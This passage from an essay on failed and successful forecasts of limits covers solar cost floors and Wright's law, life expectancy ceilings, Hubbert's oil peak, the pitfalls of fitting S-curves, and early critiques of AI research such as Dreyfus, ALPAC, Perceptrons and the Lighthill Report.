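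The FAA's forecast missed the plateau in airliner speed, the clearest such miss among the nine fields. Clock speed stalled because of a physical problem that engineers had described decades earlier. No comparable physical problem stopped airliners, since Concorde flew at Mach 2 for 27 years. Lundberg's prediction was closer than the planners' because he considered who would pay for the speed and put up with the noise.

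## Solar panels: predicted cost floors

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Other products follow a similar pattern, and solar panels are the best-known example. Forecasters who assumed a minimum cost for solar power repeatedly set it too high.

The usual measure is the price of a module, or finished panel, per watt of power it produces in full sunlight.

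### Wright's law

Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, holds that cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The solar industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), calculates a rate of 26% for module prices between 1976 and 2025, which makes b about 0.43. At that rate, a panel that costs $1 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them should cost 74 cents per watt at 200 gigawatts, 55 cents at 400 and 41 cents at 800.

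How fast costs fall each year depends on how fast production grows. With a learning rate of 26%, an industry that doubles its cumulative production every two years cuts its costs by 14% a year. If doubling takes four years, costs fall by only 7% a year, even if the technology is nowhere near a limit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) points out that when cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law is equivalent to a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

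Neither formula explains why costs fall. Making more panels gives engineers practice, but higher sales also pay for research and larger factories, and lower prices increase sales. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) accept that production does not directly cause the fall. They use production because it tends to rise along with research and effort, and is easier to measure.

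### The silicon shortage of the 2000s

A solar module cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). By 2013 it cost 82 cents per watt. From 1980 on, the price fell by about 10% a year on average, but stopped falling for about four years in the mid-2000s.

German and Spanish subsidies had raised demand for panels faster than chemical companies could expand their output of polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into most solar cells. The price of polysilicon rose from roughly $30 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $400 on the open market in 2008. In surveys by the US Energy Information Administration, the average panel price rose from about $3.00 per watt in 2004 to $3.50 in 2006 and was still about $3.50 in 2008.

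Some investors concluded that crystalline silicon panels had no future and backed thin-film panels, which need little or no silicon. Solyndra, a thin-film company in California, received a $535 million US government loan guarantee in 2009 and went bankrupt in 2011. By then, new polysilicon plants had opened and the price of polysilicon had collapsed. First Solar, a larger thin-film company, survived, but crystalline silicon kept most of the market.

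Module prices dropped to about $2.00 in 2010 and $1.15 in 2012. A steady 10% annual decline from 2004 would have brought the price to $1.29 in 2012, so the pause had no lasting effect on prices. Anyone who expected panels to stay expensive until new polysilicon plants opened was right. But the shortage was not evidence of what panels would cost afterwards, because manufacturers had kept improving their cells and factories while prices were high.

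### Floors in energy models

Many explicit cost floors come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draws on their results. These models often use Wright's law, but modellers usually add a minimum cost for a technology.

Modellers used cost floors, and limits on the speed of construction, to rule out plans that built solar panels unrealistically fast. Many of the models calculate the cheapest way to supply energy over several decades, taking future costs into account from the start. Because building panels makes later panels cheaper, the cheapest plan can include far more early construction than any real industry could manage.

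Way and colleagues compared the cost floors that modellers published between 1997 and 2020 with the actual cost of solar systems, and found that costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They knew of no evidence for any of the floors. Some floor must exist because panels need glass, metal and silicon, but modellers cannot work out its level from that fact alone.

Projections without an explicit floor also underestimated how fast costs would fall. Nine modelling teams published 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6%, and none was as high as 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would have fallen by 23% at the average projected rate, compared with an actual fall of 80%.

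The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, also projected costs that were too high, even in scenarios with strong climate policies and rapid innovation. A forecast for 2020 that other researchers made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law came much closer than any of these projections, according to Way and colleagues. The models behind the projections did better with mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Modellers can reply that projections describe what follows from a set of assumptions and are not forecasts.

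Experts who gave their own estimates were cautious too. In 2008 Curtright, Morgan and Keith published a survey of 18 solar specialists. Only seven thought it more likely than not that any kind of panel would cost 30 cents per watt or less by 2030. By the end of 2025, panels cost about 9 cents.

### Testing the curves on other technologies

Extending the trend may have worked for solar power only by chance. To find out, researchers have used hindcasting, in which they make a forecast using only the data available at some past date and compare it with what happened next.

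In 2013, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed formulas for forecasting costs against historical data on 62 technologies. Wright's law and Moore's law were roughly tied as the most accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's usually was too.

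Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is the long-run trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks t years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to:

t + t² ÷ m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes as data, the result is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of this result, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

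Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because one year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. After they adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors well. Beyond about eleven years, progress was slightly slower on average than forecast, although they had less data for such long periods.

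For solar modules, they estimated a trend of about −10% a year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. These figures imply that the price should fail to fall in about one year out of four, and over about one four-year period out of seven, even if the trend never changes. The stall of the 2000s was therefore unusual but not extraordinary. (It also helped to raise the estimate of 15 points, so this isn't an independent check.)

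For 2025, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a middle estimate of 25 cents per watt and a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.27, in 2013 dollars. The actual price, about 6.5 cents in the same dollars, is within that range but near the bottom. The top of the range is about 26 times the bottom, which makes it too wide to be much use to a factory owner. It was still enough to show that a fixed floor near the 2013 price was unlikely. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

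Way and colleagues applied a similar method to Wright's law. They cite about 6,000 hindcasts for 50 technologies, in which the actual errors closely matched the predicted errors for up to twenty years. When they tested the method on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. Those tests used the amounts actually installed later, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

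The three projects are not independent, because Farmer worked on all of them and they used much of the same data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, so their results show how well a forecaster can predict the cost of a technology that is improving, but not how often a technology stops improving.

### Nuclear power, where costs rose

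Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, the same year as the earliest solar price above. Since then, the cost of electricity from new American reactors has roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. The forecasters expected cheap power and failed to predict a plateau, let alone an increase.

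Rapid growth did not prevent the cost of building nuclear plants from rising. According to Way and colleagues, nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have recently. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler found that building costs had also risen in France, even though a single state-owned utility built the reactors there in standard series. But Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, so rising costs were not inevitable.

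The most likely explanation is how people build solar panels and nuclear reactors. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes two million 500-watt panels, which factories produce in quick succession, so engineers can try a change and see the result within weeks. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity is usually a single reactor that takes years to build on site. Regulators also required more safety equipment over time, which made later reactors more expensive but also safer, an improvement that price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure.

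This explanation is easier to give now than it would have been in 1960. Wright's law describes a trend once it has appeared but doesn't predict whether one will appear, so a forecaster at the time could at least have waited for some data. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies stays roughly constant. Coal, for example, costs about what it did in 1890.

### Scoring the claims

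The table counts a claim about the rate of decline as failed if costs fell faster than the claimant expected.

| Claim | Prediction | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy models, 1997–2020 | Solar costs have a fixed floor | Not scored | Failed in many cases, open for others |
| Thin-film investors, about 2006 | Crystalline silicon will stay expensive | Failed | Failed |
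| 11 of 18 surveyed experts, 2008 | Even odds at best of 30 cents per watt by 2030 | Open | Failed |
| Nine modelling teams, 2014 | Costs fall by less than 6% a year to 2020 | Failed | Failed |
| US nuclear forecasters, several decades | Costs about a third of the eventual level | Failed | Failed |

The predicted cost floors have no five-year score because Way and colleagues report them as a group. The survey's "failed" rating is harsh, since an expert who gives an event a 40% chance isn't proved wrong when it happens. The investors' entry is the loosest example of a plateau claim because they made a bet rather than a dated statement.

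### Another pause, 2024 to 2026

Chinese manufacturers built far more factories than the market needed, and module prices fell to between 7 and 9 cents per watt in 2024 and 2025, below the cost of making them (Shaw (2026), *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*). PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* notes that these prices helped raise the roadmap's calculated learning rate to 26%, from 24.9% in an earlier edition. Part of the recent fall in prices therefore came from manufacturers selling at a loss rather than from technical progress.

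Panel prices rose in 2026, as in the 2000s, for reasons that have little to do with how cheaply manufacturers can make panels. Early in the year, they rose as silver became more expensive and China prepared to end a tax rebate on exported panels. In January, pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) reported a forecast of about 12 cents per watt for the second half of the year. By December, prices were rising in the United States ahead of new import measures but falling in Europe, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

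The fall in the cost of solar electricity has also paused. The cost was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, up from $43 the year before (PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*), after falling by almost 90% since 2010. Cheaper panels reduce only part of that cost. Much of the rest is land, labour, wiring and loans. The International Renewable Energy Agency expects further declines to 2035, but slower ones than in the past decade (TaiyangNews' *IRENA*), and it is too early to tell whether that forecast is right.

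Installations are falling too. The IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first drop in more than a decade (Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. Some large markets also now have more solar power at certain hours than their grids can use. The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027, but only to 632 gigawatts of installations in 2030, about the same as in 2025.

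Under Wright's law, slower growth in installations should by itself slow the fall in prices. The world had installed roughly 2,900 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and the IEA expects another 3,600 between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Total installations would slightly more than double in those six years, whereas solar output used to double about every two. At a learning rate of 26%, the module price would fall by about 30%, from 9 cents to a little over 6. If it fell by 10% a year instead, as in the generalized Moore's law, it would drop below 5 cents. The two laws gave nearly the same forecasts while production grew exponentially, but their forecasts now diverge. The difference is still smaller than the typical error of a six-year forecast, so the price in 2031 probably won't show which law is right.

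## Life expectancy and oil production: ceilings with numbers attached

Demographers and oil geologists usually explained how they reached their ceilings, unlike the energy modellers who set a minimum for solar costs without giving evidence. Life expectancy and oil production measure what medicine and drilling deliver, though they are not technologies themselves. Experts have published numerical limits for life expectancy since 1928 and for oil production since 1956, which is an unusually long record.

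### Broken ceilings, 1928 to 1990

Life expectancy at birth is the average age that newborns would reach if this year's death rates at every age never changed. In 1928 Louis Dublin, an American statistician, estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and from these rates calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. The American figure at the time was about 57. His estimate assumed present knowledge and no "radical innovations", but it was too low even under those assumptions, because New Zealand's non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. Dublin didn't have their data.

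*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) compiled ceilings on life expectancy that experts had published. Female life expectancy in at least one country had exceeded each ceiling published between 1928 and 1990, on average five years after publication. It had not yet exceeded some of the ceilings published after 1990.

The two demographers also plotted female life expectancy in whichever country held the record each year. It rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan, and a straight line with a slope of 0.243 years per year fitted the data almost perfectly. The men's record rose by 0.222 years per year. Most of the gains before 1950 came from fewer deaths among the young, and later gains came mainly from better survival after 65, but the trend stayed linear. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that the record would be slowing down if it were close to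 a maximum. They thought it reasonable to expect the trend to continue, in which case the record would reach 100 in about 2060.

They attacked the ceilings partly because governments used cautious forecasts to plan pensions. In 1997, for example, Japan officially forecast that life expectancy for men and women combined would be 82.95 years in 2050. Japan passed that figure by 2015.

### Olshansky's argument for a slowdown

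The most recent of the broken ceilings came from Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel's *In Search of Methuselah* (1990). They worked backward from a life expectancy of 85 and calculated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at every age to reach it. That is almost three-quarters of the reduction they expected from curing all the major degenerative diseases, so they considered it "highly unlikely" that life expectancy would exceed 85.

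Their reasoning is easy to check with figures from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*. At the death rates of 1947, 29% of Japanese girls would have died before they were 40, compared with about 1% at 2024 rates. A woman of 50 can now expect another 38.24 years, so if nobody died before 50, female life expectancy would be 88.24, only 1.1 years more than the actual figure of 87.13. Preventing every death from cancer, heart disease and stroke would raise the actual figure by 4.9 years, to 92. Saving a baby adds more than 80 years of life, while saving a woman of 90 adds between five and six. Once nearly everyone survives to old age, each further year of life expectancy therefore requires a much larger fall in death rates.

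In *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a 2024 discussion hosted by AFAR, an American charity for research on ageing, Olshansky said that the ceiling of 85 had meant about 88 for women and 82 for men. He expected gains in life expectancy to slow unless scientists found a way to slow ageing itself.

The 1990 paper also set a limit of 35 years on remaining life expectancy at age 50, which Japanese women passed in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel counted this as a broken ceiling. That is a little harsh if the limit was for both sexes together, as the limit of 85 was. Japanese men aged 50 can expect only 32.57 more years, so the average for the two sexes was only 35.4 in 2024.

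### The slowdown since 1990

Olshansky tested his prediction again in 2024 with data for 1990 to 2019 from the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, his team expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising by three years per decade, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150.

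The headline overstates the findings, because growth in life expectancy can slow without reaching an upper limit. The Independent reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990. That is about 2.2 years per decade, close to Oeppen and Vaupel's long-run rate, although rapid catch-up in South Korea and Hong Kong raises the average. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024) describes a commentary in which Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis agreed that further progress would be difficult but argued that forecasters should still consider optimistic scenarios.

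Japan is a simpler test, since its women have ranked first among countries for 41 years in a row (The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026)). Their life expectancy rose by 5.8 years between 1980 and 2000 but by only 3.1 between 2000 and 2020. It then fell during the pandemic and had not fully recovered by 2025, when it was 87.33. Oeppen and Vaupel's line, starting from Japan's 84.60 in 2000, would have reached 90.7 by 2025. About half of the shortfall had appeared by 2020, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

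Such comparisons mix people of different generations, which is a weakness. Cohort life expectancy instead measures how long people born in the same year live on average, so demographers have to forecast the deaths of those still alive. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts these deaths for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, each generation born between 1900 and 1938 had lived 0.46 years longer on average than the one born a year earlier. At that rate, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave smaller gains for the later generations, between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and none of these generations reached an average of 100.

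To test whether the methods underestimated life expectancy, Andrade and colleagues applied them to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy was already known. Some methods' forecasts were too low, by as much as 2.4 years on average. Errors of that size would explain between 13% and 79% of the gap between the new forecasts for the leading countries and the old trend, depending on the method, leaving as little as 21% of the gap unexplained.

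The better evidence for a slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from deaths that have already happened. More than half of the slowdown is due to death rates among children under five, which fell so far in the early twentieth century that they now have little further to fall. Andrade and colleagues found that even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy would still rise more slowly than it once did. They do not regard this as evidence for or against a biological limit.

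### Is biology the cause?

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 450 regions of Western Europe, gains in life expectancy slowed more where life expectancy was lowest than where it was highest. In the lowest tenth of regions, women gained 94 days a year in the 1990s but only 39 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, the gain fell from 60 days to 44. If a biological limit were the cause, the regions closest to it should have slowed first. The slowdown was also closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, well before the ages at which such a limit should matter most.

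*The US life expectancy rebound* similarly attributes the American stall between 2010 and 2019, when life expectancy rose by only 0.1 years, to drug overdoses and a lack of progress against heart disease. American life expectancy then fell during the pandemic but reached a record 79.0 years in 2024. Much of the recent slowdown therefore seems to come from social conditions and preventable disease, although Olshansky's arithmetic still explains why further gains are hard in countries where people already live long.

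Bonnet and colleagues concluded that gains in the leading regions had remained fairly stable and that longevity could continue to rise. This only partly supports Oeppen and Vaupel, whose trend lines rose by 89 days a year for women and 81 for men. Between 1992 and 2019, the European record rose by 82 days a year for men, about the same as the old trend, but by only 49 for women, little more than half the old rate.

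Oeppen and Vaupel correctly dismissed the early ceilings but were too confident that the straight-line rise would continue. Olshansky correctly predicted slower gains, but Hong Kong now slightly exceeds his ceiling of 85 years. Figures for 2025 from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare put life expectancy there at 88.73 years for women and 83.27 for men, an average of 86. No country in the ministry's comparison averages more than 85, and Hong Kong is a city, where incomes and access to hospitals may be better than in a whole country. But a biological limit should apply to cities too, and Olshansky included Hong Kong in his own test.

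### Hubbert's peak and the shale boom

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. The earlier date assumed that drillers would extract 150 billion barrels in total, which he considered likely, and the later date assumed a generous 200 billion. Both totals included the roughly 52 billion barrels already pumped. Yearly production had started at zero and must eventually return to zero, so he drew a bell-shaped curve by hand for each total, with the area under the curve equal to that total. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years because production was growing so quickly.

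The table gives approximate figures from the US Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Crude oil, million barrels a day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 7.2 | Hubbert published his forecast |
| 1970 | 9.6 | Production peaked |
| 1985 | 9.0 | Alaskan oil had partly reversed the decline |
| 2008 | 5.0 | Production reached its lowest level since the 1940s |
| 2018 | 11.0 | Production passed the 1970 peak |
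| 2024 | 13.2 | Production set another record |

Production peaked in the year Hubbert's more generous curve had predicted, but at a level about 17% higher. For almost four decades, his forecast looked like one of the best in the history of the oil industry. Then drillers learned to extract oil cheaply from shale and other dense rock, which holds oil too tightly for it to flow into an ordinary well. They turn the well sideways along the rock layer, then pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Production more than doubled in ten years.

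Hubbert was right that ordinary American oil fields would decline. But he based his estimate of total production on what drillers of his day could expect to extract. Americans have now pumped well over 200 billion barrels, not counting Alaska.

His forecast for the world did worse. He expected production to peak at about 12 billion barrels a year, but by 2000 the world was pumping about twice that. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) dates his predicted peak to between 1985 and 2000 and plots a long series of later forecasts, taken from a list on Wikipedia. Forecasters repeatedly announced that the peak was close, but world production continued to rise. They had plenty of data, and they were surely right that oil is finite. Not all of them fitted curves, so curve fitting can't explain all the failures.

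### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Prediction | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | Life expectancy cannot exceed 64.75 | Failed | Failed |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | At most 35 more years at age 50 | Open | Failed for women |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | At most 85 years at birth | Open | Open |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | Gains must slow | Open | Held |
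| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | The record keeps rising by 2.5 years per decade | Open | Failed for women |
| Andrade and colleagues, 2025 | Gains slow by 37% to 52% across generations | Open | Open |
| Hubbert, 1956 | US oil production peaks by about 1970 | Open | Held |
| Hubbert, 1956 | World oil production peaks between 1985 and 2000 | Open | Open |

Twenty years is too short to judge several of these claims. Hubbert's American forecast is scored "held" because production was falling in 1976, but in 2018 it would have been scored "held for the component only". His world forecast was still undecided in 1976 and failed later. Olshansky's life expectancy ceiling of 85 had not been passed by 2010, but Hong Kong later passed it.

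### Why growth data do not reveal a ceiling

Forecasters often look for a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to past growth. Sandberg and colleagues explain why this rarely works. The logistic curve follows this equation:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y ÷ L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. The part in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1, so growth is about k × y and the ceiling has no visible effect. For example, if k is 10% and y is 2, the quantity grows by 9.8% a year with a ceiling of 100 and by 9.98% with a ceiling of 1,000. Few real measurements are precise enough to show the difference.

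Three error-free readings would be enough to calculate the ceiling if growth followed a logistic curve exactly, but nobody can know in advance that a real process will. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth doesn't slow at all until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. They draw four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The curves are identical up to 0.25, where the lowest starts to bend. The second bends at 0.5 and the third at 1, while the fourth keeps growing at the full rate until 2.5. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken below 0.25 could not show a forecaster which of the four curves the process was following.

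The first people to buy a new product may behave differently from everyone else, so early sales are a poor guide to how many will follow. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and in how long people took to become infectious. Case numbers were the same in both for 18 days, then diverged widely.

Fitted curves also tend to place the turning point, where growth stops accelerating, close to the date of the forecast. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues fitted a new logistic curve as each day's data came in. The estimated turning point kept moving forward with the current date until the real one arrived. One reason is that early data provide no scale for the ceiling except the current level, and estimates tend to settle at about twice that level. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so such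 an estimate puts the turning point at the present. Random dips in growth make this worse because they look like the start of a slowdown. The same bias could affect an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons, discussed later.

In July 2020 a team using a logistic model predicted that covid infections would total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021 the true number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound in most cases.

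Outside knowledge, such as the growth rate, helps in estimating a ceiling. One test used five noisy readings from before the turning point of a curve whose ceiling was 1, and was repeated 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate also had to be estimated and 1.04 when it was already known. The test was easy, though, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

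Hubbert also took his ceiling from outside the production data, using estimates of how much oil was in the ground. The total pumped so far follows an S-curve, and yearly production peaks where that curve is steepest. Putting the 52 billion barrels already pumped and production of 2.5 billion a year into the logistic equation gives a peak in about 1965 for a ceiling of 150 billion barrels and about 1972 for 200 billion, close to what he drew by hand. A ceiling of 400 billion would have moved the peak to about 1990. Hubbert could not have worked out which ceiling was right from the production figures alone.

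A fitted curve gives a useful estimate of the ceiling only once the data run past the turning point, because early readings mostly determine the growth rate and later ones the ceiling. Even then, the fit describes only the process that produced the data. By 2000, American oil production had been past its peak for thirty years, so a fitted curve could have estimated the ceiling for ordinary wells quite well. It would still have missed the shale boom, because almost none of the oil produced by then had come from shale.

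## Early AI research: the verdicts of 1965 to 1984

Unlike demographers and oil geologists, critics of early artificial intelligence (AI) research mostly did not put figures on the limits they claimed, so their claims are harder to score. Some of them also advised the agencies that paid for the research, so a claim that progress had stopped could help to stop it. AI funding collapsed twice, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, periods that people in the field call AI winters.

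### Dreyfus on the digital computer, 1965

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell led an AI programme at the RAND Corporation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the programme.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reviewed published results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of these fields, Dreyfus found quick success on easy cases, followed by very little further progress. He compared calling such results progress to climbing a tree and claiming to be nearer the moon. For example, a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, but their chess program lost to a ten-year-old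 novice in 1960. The number theory that another researcher had promised for 1963 never appeared.

Dreyfus argued that digital computers work in separate, unambiguous steps, while people also think in ways that cannot be divided into steps. A chess player notices that one corner of the board looks weak before calculating any moves. People also see which features of a problem are essential and use context to understand ambiguous words. Dreyfus therefore expected computers to advance in tasks with simple, complete rules, such as logic and draughts, but to make little progress in chess and none in everyday language or the recognition of varied patterns.

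He left open the possibility of intelligent machines but said they would take "computers of an entirely different sort", more like the brain. In the meantime, he recommended that people and digital computers share the work.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied from MIT that Dreyfus had relied on old papers and never explained how he measured progress. Papert also reported that a computer had since beaten Dreyfus at chess. His most important objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

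### ALPAC on machine translation, 1966

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work, mainly to read Russian science. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

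Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is about human translators. One government service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand words of English, while the Air Force paid about $36 per thousand words of Russian for machine translation that people then corrected. In tests on physics texts, people reading uncorrected machine output were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people reading human translations. One system left readers to choose between words, as in "safe/not dangerous/secure".

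ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It defined machine translation as turning general scientific text into useful English without human editing. The committee compared recent output with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is prepared from coal", and found the older ones more readable. The demonstrators had used simple, selected text, which made the problem look easier than it was.

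ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, though people often remember it as having called for an end to research. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for this, more than the $2 million the agencies had been spending on average. The committee also recommended work on tools for human translators, such as automatic glossaries.

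In *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, Titus (1967) reported that government research administrators had met to compare objections to the ALPAC report. They complained that its data were about two years old and pointed to scientists at Oak Ridge, a nuclear laboratory, who read unedited machine translations and liked getting them quickly. Ross Macdonald, who directed the translation project at Georgetown University, thought freely usable machine translation could be ready in four or five years for $150,000 a year.

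The National Science Foundation's information office stopped supporting machine translation directly. The Air Force, which had supplied almost half of the $20 million, had hardly changed its programme by March 1967. Slocum (1985) writes that sponsors adopted ALPAC's recommendations except for long-term spending on computational linguistics.

Hutchins (1996) shows in *ALPAC* that American machine translation research was declining before the ALPAC committee first met. The universities of Washington and Michigan had ended their projects in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Two other American projects continued into the 1970s. Hutchins still blames the committee's report for at least ten years of neglect in the United States, because it convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation had failed.

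### "Perceptrons" and exclusive-or, 1969

The next verdict came from an uncommissioned book, *Perceptrons*. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, wrote it about the mathematics of a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights whenever it gives a wrong answer.

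Exclusive-or takes two inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t.

| Inputs | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | t is at least 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | a is greater than t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | b is greater than t |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | a + b is at most t |

The middle two rows mean that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t. This contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights works.

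A second layer solves the problem. One unit fires if either input is 1, another fires only if both are, and a third fires when the first does and the second does not.

Minsky and Papert knew this, and their theorems went well beyond exclusive-or. The perceptrons they studied had fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, which fed a single layer of adjustable weights. They proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the entire image. Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block objected in a 1970 review that people can't tell at a glance whether the number is odd either.

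The theorems did not cover what networks with several adjustable layers could learn. On that question, Minsky and Papert gave only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Such networks were hard to train because nobody had a good way to work out which of the inner weights to change when a network gave a wrong answer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train them and had moved on to signal processing by the mid-1960s.

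### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion, 1973

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman asked for an independent opinion from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot-building, which was supposed to link the other two. It counted any program that mimicked human skills in a game or toy world as a robot. It found respectable achievements in the first two areas, though fewer than researchers had hoped for, and much less in robot-building.

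As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program must find which of its stored facts together will solve a problem. Each fact can be included or left out, so 10 facts can form 1,024 sets, 20 facts about a million and 40 facts about a trillion. If the program has to check every set, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts in the same time.

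Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge that the programs could use to decide what to ignore. A program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements did well because its makers had studied the chemistry carefully. The best chess programs played at the level of county club players, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the programs' rules for judging a position.

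He concluded that a general-purpose program able to solve a wide range of problems "seems as remote as ever". He reported a widespread view that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge before 2000, and he refused to speculate beyond that date. He wrote that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but he expected substantial advances in automation and in models of the nervous system over the next 25 years. He made no detailed recommendations about funding.

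Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that what Lighthill called robot-building was basic research aimed at finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. Sutherland doubted that the other two areas could flourish without it. The BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three other scientists in June 1973.

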